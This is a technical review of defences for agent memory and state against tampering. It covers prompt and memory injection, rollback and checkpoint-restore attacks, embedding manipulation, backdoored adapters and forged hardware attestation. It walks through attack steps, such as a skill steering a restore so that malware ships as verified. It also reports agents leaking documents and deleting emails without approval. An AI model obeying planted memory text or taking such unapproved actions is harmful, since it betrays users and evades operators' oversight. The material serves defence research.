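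The Agentic AI Foundation reports that in a test by Shub Argha of Arcade.dev, a company that builds tools for agents, a warning that stored context came from another agent cut one kind of contamination from 88.8 to 33.3 per cent. The Foundation still calls the warning "a terrible security boundary." It doesn't name the model, give the number of trials or define contamination, so the figures can't support a general estimate.

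The available results support adding tracing first for an assistant that reads email from strangers, since a stranger can attack it without breaking into any system. For an agent that makes payments from memory on rented storage, the results also support a freshness check. Faulty summaries may well be the most common problem in daily use because they need no attacker, but nobody has measured how often they occur well enough to rank them against the other problems.

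### Signatures and lineage in MemLineage's tests

Ouyang and Hou ran three scripted attacks against an unprotected memory, a version with only signatures and a log, and the full MemLineage system with lineage:

1. In a test modelled on AgentPoison, a writer without a registered key plants an entry.
2. In a test modelled on MemoryGraft, the attacker gets a poisoned entry stored under the agent's own key.
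3. In the team's own test, the agent summarises an untrusted document and later acts on the summary.

All three attacks succeeded against the unprotected memory. Signatures and the log stopped only the first, because the entries in the other two had valid signatures. Lineage stopped all three. A simpler policy that withheld stored memories from the agent also stopped all three, but it blocked all four harmless workflows tested. MemLineage allowed all four.

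The scripts fix both the attack and the agent's response, so each result can only be complete success or complete failure, and 1,000 repetitions gave identical output. The test shows that the rules work as intended, but it doesn't estimate how often an attack would work on a live agent. The default settings failed against the three workarounds that Ouyang and Hou devised.

They also tried the third attack on commercial models. The agent summarised an outside vendor's document in one session, and they tested whether the summary made the agent send an unwanted email in the next. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals.

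| Model | Trials per defence | No defence | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.3-codex | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 10 | 20% (6–51) | 0% (0–28) |
| gpt-5.2 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

The intervals for the two vulnerable models overlap, so these trials are only modest evidence that MemLineage caused the difference. The trials with gpt-5.2 did not test the defence, because that model never attempted the email.

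In a test of MemLineage on six pairs of banking task and attack, the success rate without a defence depended heavily on the set-up, and so did the defence's apparent benefit. With gpt-5.3-codex in its normal configuration, the attack succeeded on one of the six pairs without a defence and on none with MemLineage. The team then told the agent to trust workflow records in tool output and made the planted text look like such a record. The attack now succeeded on all six pairs, both without a defence and with signatures alone, but still on none with lineage. In another run, the user asked only a neutral question, and the same model ignored the planted instruction even without protection, so a defence tested only in that setting would have shown no benefit.

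### ElephantAgent against five other defences

Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using two attacks. In one, an outside review service changed its tool description after approval so the agent would copy internal notes into its request. In the other, the attacker restored an old instruction file that still approved an outside vendor for confidential patches. The table shows the number of trials out of ten in which the secret text reached the attacker. All the systems used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

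| System | What it does | Changed tool description | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage | Signs entries and traces their origins | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | Compares the reasoning that related memories lead to | 10 | 7 |
| MCP tool pinning | Stores a digest of each approved tool description | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | Plans from trusted input and checks where information flows | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | Uses a model to extract only the needed data from tool results | 8 | 10 |
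| DeepSeek Harness | The original agent, with no added defence | 5 | 10 |
| ElephantAgent | Compares the agent's state with an outside ledger | 0 | 0 |

All five rival defences leaked under the rollback attack. A-MemGuard avoided three leaks because its model happened to classify the old policy as unsafe for the task and returned no memory. Tool pinning rejected every changed description in the first attack, but in the rollback the attacker restored the old pins along with the old file.

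Three of the defences leaked more often than the unprotected agent when the tool description changed, but they probably didn't make the agent less safe. Several of the rival defences ran from their own published code and configurations, so the agent around them may have differed too, and with only ten trials the difference could be due to chance. The MemLineage result is especially uncertain because the official code wasn't available and the team used a third-party version. However, its failure under rollback follows from its design, since every entry in the old file still has a valid signature.

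All 140 of the team's attacks on ElephantAgent's own mechanism, ten for each of 14 variants, also failed. Repeating an attack ten times adds little evidence, because a cryptographic check refuses the same mismatch every time. The variety of the attacks matters more, and the protocol's designers came up with all 14 variants. None of the variants involved breaking the trusted execution environment or stealing the ledger's keys, both of which the proof assumes can't happen.

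ElephantAgent doesn't keep planted text out of memory, so the user has to remove it afterwards by returning to an earlier state.

### PerMIT on Trojan Hippo

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT against the Trojan Hippo attacks. They planted the attack text in untrusted memory and ran the agent in a later session. They then tried directly to pass an address retrieved from that memory to the email tool. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's address reached the tool.

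| Configuration | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, search over past text | 0% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| No defence, recent history | 0% | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| PerMIT, every request approved | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| PerMIT, acting model checks requests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PerMIT, either small Qwen model checks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the gate approved everything, yet the attack success rate on Kimi-K2.5 still fell from 80 to 10 per cent. Much of the protection in this test therefore came from keeping untrusted text away from the acting model, or from the reader model, which sometimes returned clean text or refused to cooperate. The gate's decisions could remove only the remaining ten points. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are weak evidence about PerMIT, because the attacks also failed on that model without a defence.

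The same pattern held for two open models that were more vulnerable without PerMIT. Attacks on recent history succeeded 40 per cent of the time against Qwen-3.6-27B and 75 per cent against Gemma-4-31B without PerMIT, but never succeeded with PerMIT when a model checked the requests. The baseline configurations that Jiang and colleagues describe in detail had 20 cases each. If the PerMIT tests also had 20 cases each, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 16 per cent, using Ouyang and Hou's method for calculating intervals.

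PerMIT also preserved more of the agent's abilities than most of the alternatives. On the measure that drops sharply when any one ability fails, agents that checked their own requests scored between 79 and 90. Undefended agents that searched past text scored between 54 and 99, and PerMIT outscored them on every model except GPT-5.4. The comparison is between whole systems, so PerMIT may have scored higher only because its reader is better at finding memories.

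The team also submitted 12 entries to a memory shared by up to 90 agents. All 12 contained direct injections, and none gained enough approvals for general use. The team hasn't yet tested an adversary who keeps rewriting an attack until it deceives a live checking model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* rewrites its attacks for each safeguard, so its rates of 0 to 5 per cent aren't directly comparable with PerMIT's zeros.

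### Safeguards against kinds of change

The table below covers each safeguard on its own, combining the results in this section with those from earlier ones. "Yes" means the safeguard blocks or exposes the change. "Tested" means somebody ran the attack against a working system, and "inferred" means the answer follows from the design. The log column assumes that an outsider holds a recent digest of the history, and the hardware column assumes sealed storage without a counter.

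| Change | Signed entries | Append-only log | Attested hardware | Freshness check | Tracing of origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry from an unregistered writer | Yes, tested | Yes if unlogged, inferred | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | No, inferred |
| Edited entry | Yes, tested | Yes, tested | Yes, inferred | Yes, tested | No, inferred |
| Deleted entry | No, inferred | Yes, tested | Yes, inferred | Yes, inferred | No, inferred |
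| Rollback | No, tested | Yes, inferred | No, inferred | Yes, tested | No, tested |
| Fork | No, inferred | Yes, tested | No, inferred | Yes, inferred | No, inferred |
| Changed tool description | No, tested | No, inferred | No, inferred | Yes, tested | Mixed, tested |
| Planted text that the agent stores | No, tested | No, tested | No, inferred | No, tested | Yes, tested |
| Faulty summary without an attacker | No, inferred | No, inferred | No, inferred | No, inferred | Partly, inferred |

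Tracing has a mixed result for changed tool descriptions because ACE stopped the attack and MemLineage didn't. It is rated "partly" for faulty summaries because recording the source lets someone compare the summary with the original, but the software won't detect the error automatically.

A "yes" can also mean different things. A log exposes a deletion when somebody checks it, which may be weeks after the agent has ordered from the wrong supplier. A freshness check stops the agent before it acts, but the company then can't use the agent until somebody repairs the state. Tracing may block only the payment and leave the planted text in memory.

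No safeguard in the table has a "yes" in every row. For the supplier file, combining a freshness check with tracing would cover every deliberate attack listed, but nobody has published a test of the two together.

### What a shared test would need

Most of these teams tested their own designs against attackers they had chosen. Ouyang and Hou exclude attackers who can tamper with the host computer, so they don't claim that MemLineage stops the rollback that defeated it in Jin and colleagues' comparison. MemLineage doesn't cover tool descriptions either. Jin and colleagues treat planted text as something to repair afterwards. A company choosing a defence still needs to know about these failures, because real attackers aren't limited to the attacks a threat model covers.

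Each existing benchmark covers only part of the problem. AgentDojo, which is widely used to test agents against planted instructions, has no memory that lasts between sessions. Ouyang and Hou confirmed this by inspecting all 97 of its user tasks. *Trojan Hippo Bench* has lasting memory and adaptive attacks, but it covers only an email assistant and gives the attacker no direct access to the storage. Jin and colleagues test attacks on both storage and tool descriptions, but with only one scenario for each.

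A shared test would run every defence around the same agent and model over many sessions. Attackers could plant text in some trials and edit, delete, restore or fork the stored files in others. Testers would need time to adapt the attacks to each defence, and the unprotected agent would have to fail often enough for any improvement to show. The test would report the success rate of the whole attack, because a figure such as InjecMEM's 76.6 per cent leaves out cases in which the search never found the planted record. It should also include ordinary tasks with no attacker, to count the harmless actions that a defence blocks and measure how often the agent's own summaries go wrong.

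Outside teams should run it, ideally with each designer's official code. The policy that blocks sending in untrusted sessions had a proof and a perfect score in its designers' tests, but when Jiang and colleagues ran the supplied code with GLM-5, two of 20 attacks succeeded with each of two memory types. They traced the failures to the fault in the email search, which the original tests hadn't revealed.

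## How much state has to be measured

A freshness check rejects a restored supplier file because the file's digest differs from the one in the ledger. If an attacker changes something the digest doesn't cover, the digests still match and the agent carries on. Designers therefore have to decide what the digest should cover, and they disagree about how much. An agent's behaviour can depend on its notes, the files it works on, a search index, saved calculations or the model's weights, and some of these change constantly for legitimate reasons.

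### A small boundary and what it leaves out

Jin and colleagues include a component in ElephantAgent's digest only if it passes three tests:

1. It is a stable input that the agent relies on when it plans.
2. It has a canonical encoding.
3. Protecting it improves security enough to justify the cost.

Tool descriptions, instructions, the transcript and the agent's notes pass all three tests. Workspace files such as logs and build outputs fail the first, because compilers and running services rewrite them between queries. If the digest covered these files, the guard could stop the agent after every build. When the agent opens one of these files, the contents enter the transcript as a tool result, and the digest covers them from then on.

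The team tested tampering with such a file. The agent kept a copy of a software package's release notes in its workspace, and the attacker added a planted request to that copy between two queries. Every continuity check passed in all ten trials. The agent then read the file, and the guard committed the planted request to the ledger as part of an ordinary tool result. An auditing model later found the right step each time, and the guard restored the state from before that step.

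This attack doesn't break continuity as Jin and colleagues define it, because a file outside the boundary has no authority over the agent. But a language model may follow an instruction wherever it appears. Recovery also doesn't repair the workspace, so the agent could read the altered notes again unless somebody replaced them.

A user can choose files to include inside the boundary, but this takes more storage and time. The guard saved a sealed copy of the whole state after every query, and in the coding tasks these copies took up roughly two and a half times as much space as the state.

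### Genuine checkpoints that are unsafe to restore

Wu and colleagues show that the boundary of a checkpoint can cause harm even if nobody tampers with storage. Restoring a checkpoint of the framework, the workspace or the whole machine may leave anything outside it in its current state. The agent can then resume from a combination of old and new state that never existed before.

One of their attacks uses Hermes, an agent whose checkpoints cover project files:

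1. A repository contains malware. Hermes saves a checkpoint just before the agent edits the files.
2. The agent removes the malware, and a trusted scanner passes the cleaned files.
3. A malicious skill sends the agent to a release file that doesn't exist, and recommends restoring the checkpoint when the step fails.
4. The user restores it. The malware returns, but the agent still has the clean scan result.
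5. The agent releases the infected files as verified.

The attacker falsely pairs a genuine checkpoint of the original files with a genuine scan result for the cleaned ones. A signature on either record would verify because neither is forged. If the scan result included a digest of the files it covered, the agent could compare that digest with the files before releasing them. ElephantAgent's digest would not reveal a restore of the workspace alone unless the user had enrolled the workspace files for protection.

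Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which a faithful restore can be unsafe:

1. Missing state: the checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs, as in the malware attack.
2. Mismatched state: the restored parts come from different moments, such as a passing test result and the files from before the fix.
3. A changed world: the restored state relies on an outside fact that is no longer true, such as a recipient list that includes someone who has since left the company.
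4. A different replay: the agent repeats a step and gets another result. A faulty program might pass a random selection of tests on the second attempt.
5. A forgotten action: something the agent did outside the system remains in effect, but the restored agent has no record of it.

They also turned the third and fifth into attacks. In Cline, the user restored a task to the point where the agent was about to add a forwarding rule to a test mailbox. The mail service had meanwhile switched to the real mailbox, so the agent added the rule there. In LangGraph, a payment went through, but an attacker's receipt service returned an error before the next checkpoint. The restored agent paid again under the same approval.

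To see how common these failures are, the team ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five frameworks. They restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each of the 1,735 executions. The table shows how many executions had each failure.

| Failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Mismatched state | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
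| A changed world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| A different replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| A forgotten action | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

E2B's machine checkpoints had neither of the first two failures, which is good evidence that a wider boundary helps with state inside the system. A wider boundary can't restore state outside the system or make a model produce the same output again. The table doesn't rank the frameworks by safety, because they save checkpoints at different times and the team chose when E2B saved its checkpoints.

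The team counted state as security-relevant if changing it could alter the outcome of the task, whether or not an attacker could profit, so these figures also don't mean that two-thirds of restores are dangerous. However, they turned 30 sampled failures into attacks, and all 30 worked. The low figure for forgotten actions probably understates the risk to a purchasing agent, because few of the tasks involved payments or messages. In a separate test of 96 workflows involving actions with lasting effects outside the agent, the team interrupted the agent between taking the action and recording it. Recovery repeated or skipped the action in 90 cases when the agent acted first, and in 93 when it recorded the action first.

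A digest also doesn't reflect changes in what the saved text refers to, which can cause trouble. The digest of "order from the current supplier" stays the same when the supplier changes. The team found 1,357 references in saved state to things such as "now" and "current state".

### State that is hard to hash

Some kinds of state are difficult to encode exactly, and for others a matching digest shows less than it seems to.

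| State | What software could hash | What a match would show |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Rounded values recomputed from the text | The stored values encode this text |
| Search index | Its entries and links, in a Merkle tree | The index is the approved one |
| Summary | The summary and the transcript it replaced | Neither has changed |
| Model output | The recorded output and its prompt | Which output the agent recorded |
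| Shared memory | A root over all entries | Which version an agent read |
| Weights and adapters | Every weight file in use | Which model ran |

### Embeddings and indexes

An operator can leave embeddings out of the digest and rebuild them from the text when in doubt, but rebuilding can be slow. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) reports that a small Raspberry Pi computer needed about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages. Publishers therefore often supply text and embeddings together under one signature. The signature doesn't show that the embeddings encode the text, so a dishonest publisher could attach embeddings that make the agent retrieve a harmless-looking passage for the wrong question.

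A verifier can recompute each embedding, but tiny differences between processors or batch sizes may prevent an exact match. The obvious solution is to accept any embedding within some small angle *α* of the recomputed one. An attacker can then use the whole allowance. Let *m*(*q*) be the margin for question *q*, meaning the angle by which the right passage beats its nearest rival. Turning the rival towards the question by *α* puts it first whenever *m*(*q*) < *α*, so

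share of questions exposed = |{*q* : *m*(*q*) < *α*}| / |*Q*|

where *Q* is the set of questions that the search originally answered with the right passage. With an allowance of 2.6 degrees, 25 per cent of questions were exposed on one embedding model and 17 per cent on another. An attacker who didn't know the exact wording could redirect only 4.5 and 2.3 per cent. The team also tried an allowance of 25.3 degrees, wide enough for nearly all the honest differences between a compressed embedding model and the full version. It exposed at least 98 per cent of questions to an attacker who knew the wording. In a test on the Raspberry Pi, an attack within this larger allowance cut correct answers from 75 to 39 per cent.

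Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose an exact check for stores that round embeddings to save space. The verifier recomputes the rounded values from the text and accepts a neighbouring value only where its own result lies almost on a rounding boundary. It then overwrites the publisher's values with its own. The check accepted every honest embedding in their samples on three platforms and caught all 60 altered embeddings that had passed an angle check. Coarse rounding makes the exact check easier because it absorbs small differences in the computed values.

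A plain digest may be enough for an operator who never changes the configuration. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) tested three embedding models and found that each gave identical results when rerun in the same configuration.

Many indexes also link entries in a graph, and the links determine which embeddings a search examines. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (2026) builds a Merkle tree over such a graph, so the owner signs one root and users can check search results against it. With *V3DB* (2026), a storage provider can prove on request that results came from a committed snapshot, without revealing the snapshot. Neither proof shows whether an embedding matched its text when the owner committed it.

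### Summaries and model outputs

When a summary replaces a transcript, software can hash both and keep the original elsewhere. The hashes show which transcript the summary replaced, but not whether the summary kept what mattered. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents worked under three rules while their software repeatedly summarised the context. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. A summary omitted the instruction to wait, and the agent deleted ten emails without approval.

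*Governance Decay* (2026) reports that an attacker can also encourage such omissions. Its remedy is to pin the rules, which means keeping them apart from the text the software summarises. Software can check a pinned rule exactly because its wording never changes.

Generating the summary again wouldn't verify it, since the result may differ. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that the length and content of summaries became less stable as the context grew. A verifier can't expect to reproduce other model outputs either, so ElephantAgent hashes the recorded output. A verifier can use the hash to check what the agent recorded, but an attacker who can crash the agent before it commits the output may be able to make the model generate a new one. Wu and colleagues warn that repeated restores could let an attacker keep trying until the model makes a favourable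 decision.

The saved calculations that speed up a model are harder to notice. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) studied agents that had considered and rejected a plan containing an attacker's text. The application deleted the text from the transcript, but the server kept the calculations derived from it. In 25 of 63 test cases, the agent then sent a sensitive document to the attacker, although the attacker's text was no longer in the request. A digest of the transcript would have matched every time, so checking it would not have revealed the remaining calculations. Rebuilding the calculations from the clean transcript prevented all 25 leaks. The problem arises when a server keeps a session's calculations after a restore, and does not affect systems that reuse calculations only for text present in the request.

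### Shared memory

ElephantAgent's defence against forks would also interfere with legitimate sharing. If two agents updated the same supplier file through separate guards, the second agent would have to stop. A single guard could handle all the writes, but every agent would then depend on it.

Alternatively, each agent could record the entries it had read and the Merkle root of the shared store. An auditor could then check whether the purchasing agent saw the June entry before it placed an order. The root would change with every write to the store, so stopping every agent that held an older root would cause many needless stops. Checking only the entries an agent relied on would cause fewer needless stops, but might miss a new entry that overrides them.

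### Weights and adapters

Weight files are easy to hash, and Omega already includes the model and its adapters in an agent's attested identity. An adapter's digest is of little use without the base model's digest, because the same adapter can have a different effect on another version of that model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) checked four public adapters for one Mistral model and found that two named a different version as their base.

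If an adapter changes during use, the operator needs a new digest for each version and a record of which version was active. A training toolkit described in *Macaron-V1* (2026) keeps each exported adapter as a fixed revision and maintains a separate, changeable record for resuming and auditing the model.

The operator also has to hash what the machine loads. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) start from a released model whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits. They teach it new facts by moving each weight slightly, but never far enough to change its rounded value. The models learned 83 to 99 per cent of a set of real facts, and rounding the weights again gave back the released values. Liu and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the original model stays recoverable and the update is a separate file that an operator can remove. But a digest of the released file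 alone would match before and after the model learned new facts.

Even a complete digest doesn't show what the weights do. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model reviewed 48 adapters with hidden harmful behaviour. It flagged none of them when given a one-page summary of the weight changes. It flagged 41 when given a comparison of model outputs, along with one of 48 clean adapters.

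### Asking whether a change was authorised

If state changes constantly, a verifier could examine each change instead of looking only for a matching digest. He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, propose that every change come with evidence: the operations performed, the signatures that authorised them, the sources and a receipt. The verifier repeats the operations on the old state, confirms that they produce the new one, and makes eight checks.

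| Check | Question |
|---|---|
| Lineage | Does the change start from the right agent and earlier state? |
| Authority | Did someone with permission approve every operation? |
| History | Do past events remain, or does an authorised deletion marker replace them? |
| Time | Does any record claim a date earlier than its evidence? |
| Beliefs | Does evidence support each new or changed belief? |
| Relationships | Do recorded interactions justify changes in whom the agent trusts? |
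| Norms | Are the protected rules intact? |
| Provenance | Can the verifier find every required source? |

One failed check makes the change invalid. If no check fails but some evidence is missing, the verdict is indeterminate, and the operator can try again once the evidence arrives. The change is valid only if every check passes.

Whether a change to memory was authorised is a separate question from whether the agent still behaves the same. The manager's June entry changes the agent's behaviour, making it buy from B instead of A, but the change is authorised. An intruder might submit the same text without permission. A test that uses only the resulting state cannot distinguish the two submissions, because they produce the same state. A proof by He and Yu covers every such test, including those that make random choices.

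He and Yu's program gave the expected verdict on all 576 generated test cases. A comparison based on similarity of wording accepted 60 per cent of the invalid changes and rejected 21 per cent of the legitimate ones. The perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules, because the same rules determined the expected verdicts. No real agent took part, and they didn't run the behavioural test they had planned as a comparison. Their definition of state excludes the model's weights, so an agent moved to a new model could pass the test and still act differently.

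### A small boundary or a wide one

The case for measuring only a small part of the state is that every mismatch is then significant. Jin and colleagues can prove what their check guarantees because each component has one exact encoding and every accepted change follows a known path. Users are also more likely to read warnings if they rarely see them.

Supporters of a wide boundary reply that attackers will use whatever it leaves out. Ding and colleagues include in persistent state an agent's permissions, credentials, unfinished tasks and the conditions that trigger it to act. An attacker who restored a revoked permission could do as much damage as one who restored an old note.

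*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes making a record each time information moves between the context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside environment. The records form a hash chain and include digests of the inputs and outputs. Some checks are exact, such as confirming after a restore that the files, transcript and saved calculations belong together. Others, such as judging whether a paraphrased rule has survived a summary, need a language model, which planted text may mislead.

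In 240 test runs with deliberate faults, these records helped locate the causes and revealed violations that logs of tool calls alone had missed. But Shah and Kathrotia assume that attackers can't alter the agent's software or the store of records, so their results don't show whether the design would withstand the attacker that ElephantAgent is built to stop.

The two approaches can work together. A mismatch in the small, exactly measured part could stop the agent, while the wider records could help people investigate. Results such as malware scans could include digests of the files they describe, so that changes to those files could be detected when the results are used, without stopping the agent after every build.

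Researchers could decide how much state the blocking check should cover by running one agent through several weeks of ordinary work and a fixed set of attacks, adding one kind of state to the digest at a time. They would record the additional attacks stopped, the honest changes that also stopped the agent, and the time added to each step. A kind of state would belong in the check if the harm it prevented outweighed the interruptions. None of these teams has reported such a comparison. The workspace-file trial shows that leaving a file out can let an attack through, but it doesn't show how often including that file would interrupt honest work.

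## How far hardware attestation can be trusted

A remote auditor learns the digest of an agent's state from the machine that holds that state. If a vendor hosts the purchasing agent, the auditor relies on a signature from a processor that may be in the vendor's own building. The signature is good evidence only if the vendor can't obtain the signing key. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that let a person with physical access to a server defeat its hardware protection, in some cases by taking that key.

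### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

The WireTap, TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks all require someone to fit a small device inside the server. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and later extended the work to newer machines with TEE.fail. A team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
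| Systems attacked | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Generation of memory chips | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer kind |
| Cost of equipment | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Attestation keys exposed | Yes, for SGX | Within reach for SGX, according to Intel | Yes, for SGX and TDX, but not for AMD |

These prices matter because defenders had assumed that such attacks required a well-funded laboratory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note in *TEE.fail* that earlier research put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. They bought theirs second-hand and assembled it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacks can also be quick. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* gives 45 minutes for extracting a machine's key. The WireTap team told The Hacker News (2025) that the result "allows any hacker to masquerade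 as genuine SGX hardware".

TEE.fail has the most serious consequences for agents because it works against TDX, which Kaviani and colleagues used to test Opal. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key from a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date, so a verifier that required the latest patches would still have accepted it. With the key, they could sign any SGX or TDX report. They also ran GPU work without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting an attestation from a different computer.

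On AMD's processors, the team stole signing keys from software inside a confidential virtual machine, but not the keys the chips use to sign attestation reports. An attacker could therefore steal an agent's signing key from such a machine while the machine's attestation remained genuine.

Sharing keys between machines makes a successful attack more damaging. Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' data private, gives every participating server the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking one server, which exposed the whole network. A memory service that used one master key for all its customers would run the same risk.

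### The makers' position

Intel (2025) said that the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks are outside the scope of its memory encryption, citing a paper it published in 2021. It did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It pointed to an optional integrity mode on recent Xeon processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in a later announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD plans no mitigations either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

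A quick fix is unlikely because the weakness lies in how the processors encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update can change this on current chips. Intel's older design for personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could encrypt only 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on servers.

The makers' position is consistent, since they had always told customers to trust whoever has physical possession of the server. But many customers buy this hardware so that they don't have to trust the operator. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that remote attestation authenticates the platform but gives no details about the environment it operates in. How far the purchasing company can trust attestation therefore depends largely on who owns the server. A vendor's administrators can't touch the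 hardware if the vendor rents a confidential virtual machine from a large cloud provider, but they can open the servers at any time if the vendor runs its own.

Renting a server doesn't remove the danger entirely. The researchers at KU Leuven say an attacker might reach it through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance, and they warn that the attack leaves no trace.

### Flaws that an administrator can exploit from a desk

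Some attacks need no physical access. Google's review of Intel TDX before its first release found ten confirmed vulnerabilities (Google Project Zero, 2023). A second review covered version 1.5, which added 34,862 lines to TDX's control software and lets operators move a protected virtual machine between servers while it runs. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports one flaw that let a malicious host take over a protected virtual machine completely, and four that leaked confidential data from the control software.

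*Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), Intel's account of the review, reports 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggested improvements in addition to the five vulnerabilities. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The most serious affected only virtual machines that permit migration, a setting the customer can check in the attestation report.

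The audit justifies more confidence in TDX because outsiders read the code and tested it on real machines, but it doesn't show how many flaws remain. The team excluded attacks that reveal memory-access patterns and had no access to one closed-source component. Six months later, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* described further TDX flaws that could let a privileged host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a customer's memory. Google had already patched its servers.

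A patch helps a distant verifier only if a machine can't pretend to have it. AMD's SEV-SNP is designed to prevent this by tying the signing key to the firmware's security version, *v*, a number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret root seed, *S*₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

*S*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*S*ᵥ)

Firmware version *v* receives a key derived from *S*ᵥ, and anyone who has *S*₂₅₅ can compute the keys for every version. An attacker who breaks old firmware can compute the keys for earlier versions but not for newer ones, because nobody can reverse the hash.

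In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to extract that root seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. AMD issued a security brief about the first stage of the attack, but said the second stage required no action because the attacker first has to exploit a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That is little help to a verifier, because the attacker can load old, vulnerable firmware, take the seed, and produce a report that claims the newest version. A cautious company could refuse reports from Milan processors.

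### What a forged report does to memory

Suppose the vendor owns the server, has stolen its attestation key, and wants the purchasing agent to order from supplier C. The vendor runs the agent without hardware protection and gives it a supplier file that names C. The vendor also keeps a copy of the correct file to show the auditor.

When the auditor sends a nonce, the vendor puts it in a report with the digest of the correct file and the approved launch measurement, then signs the report with the stolen key. The report passes all of the auditor's checks, although it has no connection with the file that the agent is reading. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the vendor forges the report after receiving the nonce.

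Some of the other safeguards still work against this vendor. The answers below follow from the designs, not from tests.

| Protection | Does it survive? | What the vendor can and can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's signature, made on her own device | Yes | It can't sign in her name, but it can withhold her entries |
| Log roots that outsiders already hold | Yes, for past entries | It can't rewrite those entries unnoticed, but it can log false new ones |
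| Freshness ledger that another company runs | Partly | It can't change the latest digest, but its agent can ignore a mismatch |
| Signatures by a key inside the TEE | No | It may read the key, or obtain it by posing as a genuine TEE |
| Sealed storage | No, if the attack reads protected memory | It may recover the encryption key |
| Trust labels and approval gates on the same server | No | It can run the agent without them |

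A surviving signature is of little use if only the agent checks it, since the vendor controls the agent. The company's payment system could verify the manager's signature itself and refuse to pay a new supplier unless it receives an entry she has signed. It would then reject a payment to supplier C regardless of the attestation report.

Secrets that a user releases after a successful attestation are also at risk. In Opal, for example, the user's device relies on attestation to verify that it is connected to the real memory software. If the device accepted a forged report, it could give an impostor the means to read and replace the memories.

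### Approved code that changes after launch

Even on genuine hardware with safe keys, a launch measurement can't show that an attacker has since taken over the approved software. Several teams have therefore tried to extend attestation to what happens while the program runs.

Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, set out a general scheme. It is a public draft from MITRE, an American research organisation, and two companies. They divide the evidence into three layers:

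| Layer | What it covers | A question about the purchasing agent's server |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The TEE and its firmware | Is the processor genuine and patched? |
| Image | The application as published | Is this the approved release of the memory software? |
| Run time | The kernel and the running programs | Has anyone altered the kernel or started an unapproved program since launch? |

Software inside the protected machine gathers the evidence at regular intervals. A component called the appraiser compares it with reference values from trusted suppliers and marks each layer as pass, alert or fail. The customer can make other systems depend on these results. For example, the service that issues the agent's credentials might renew them only while the machine passes, so a compromised agent would soon lose access to the payment system.

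The appraiser runs inside the TEE or beside it in the same protected domain. Checking a kernel may involve gigabytes of data, some of it private, and with this arrangement only the signed verdict leaves the machine. However, an owner who has broken the TEE can forge the verdict as well. Continuous attestation therefore helps against an intruder on a machine whose TEE is intact, but not against someone who has stolen the hardware key.

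EXIA works from the inputs. Huang, Kao and colleagues, in *EXIA*, start from the observation that attacks on a running program's memory begin when the program receives something its user did not intend. They model the protected program as a machine that moves from state to state as inputs arrive, and they measure every input in order:

*E* = *M*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ)

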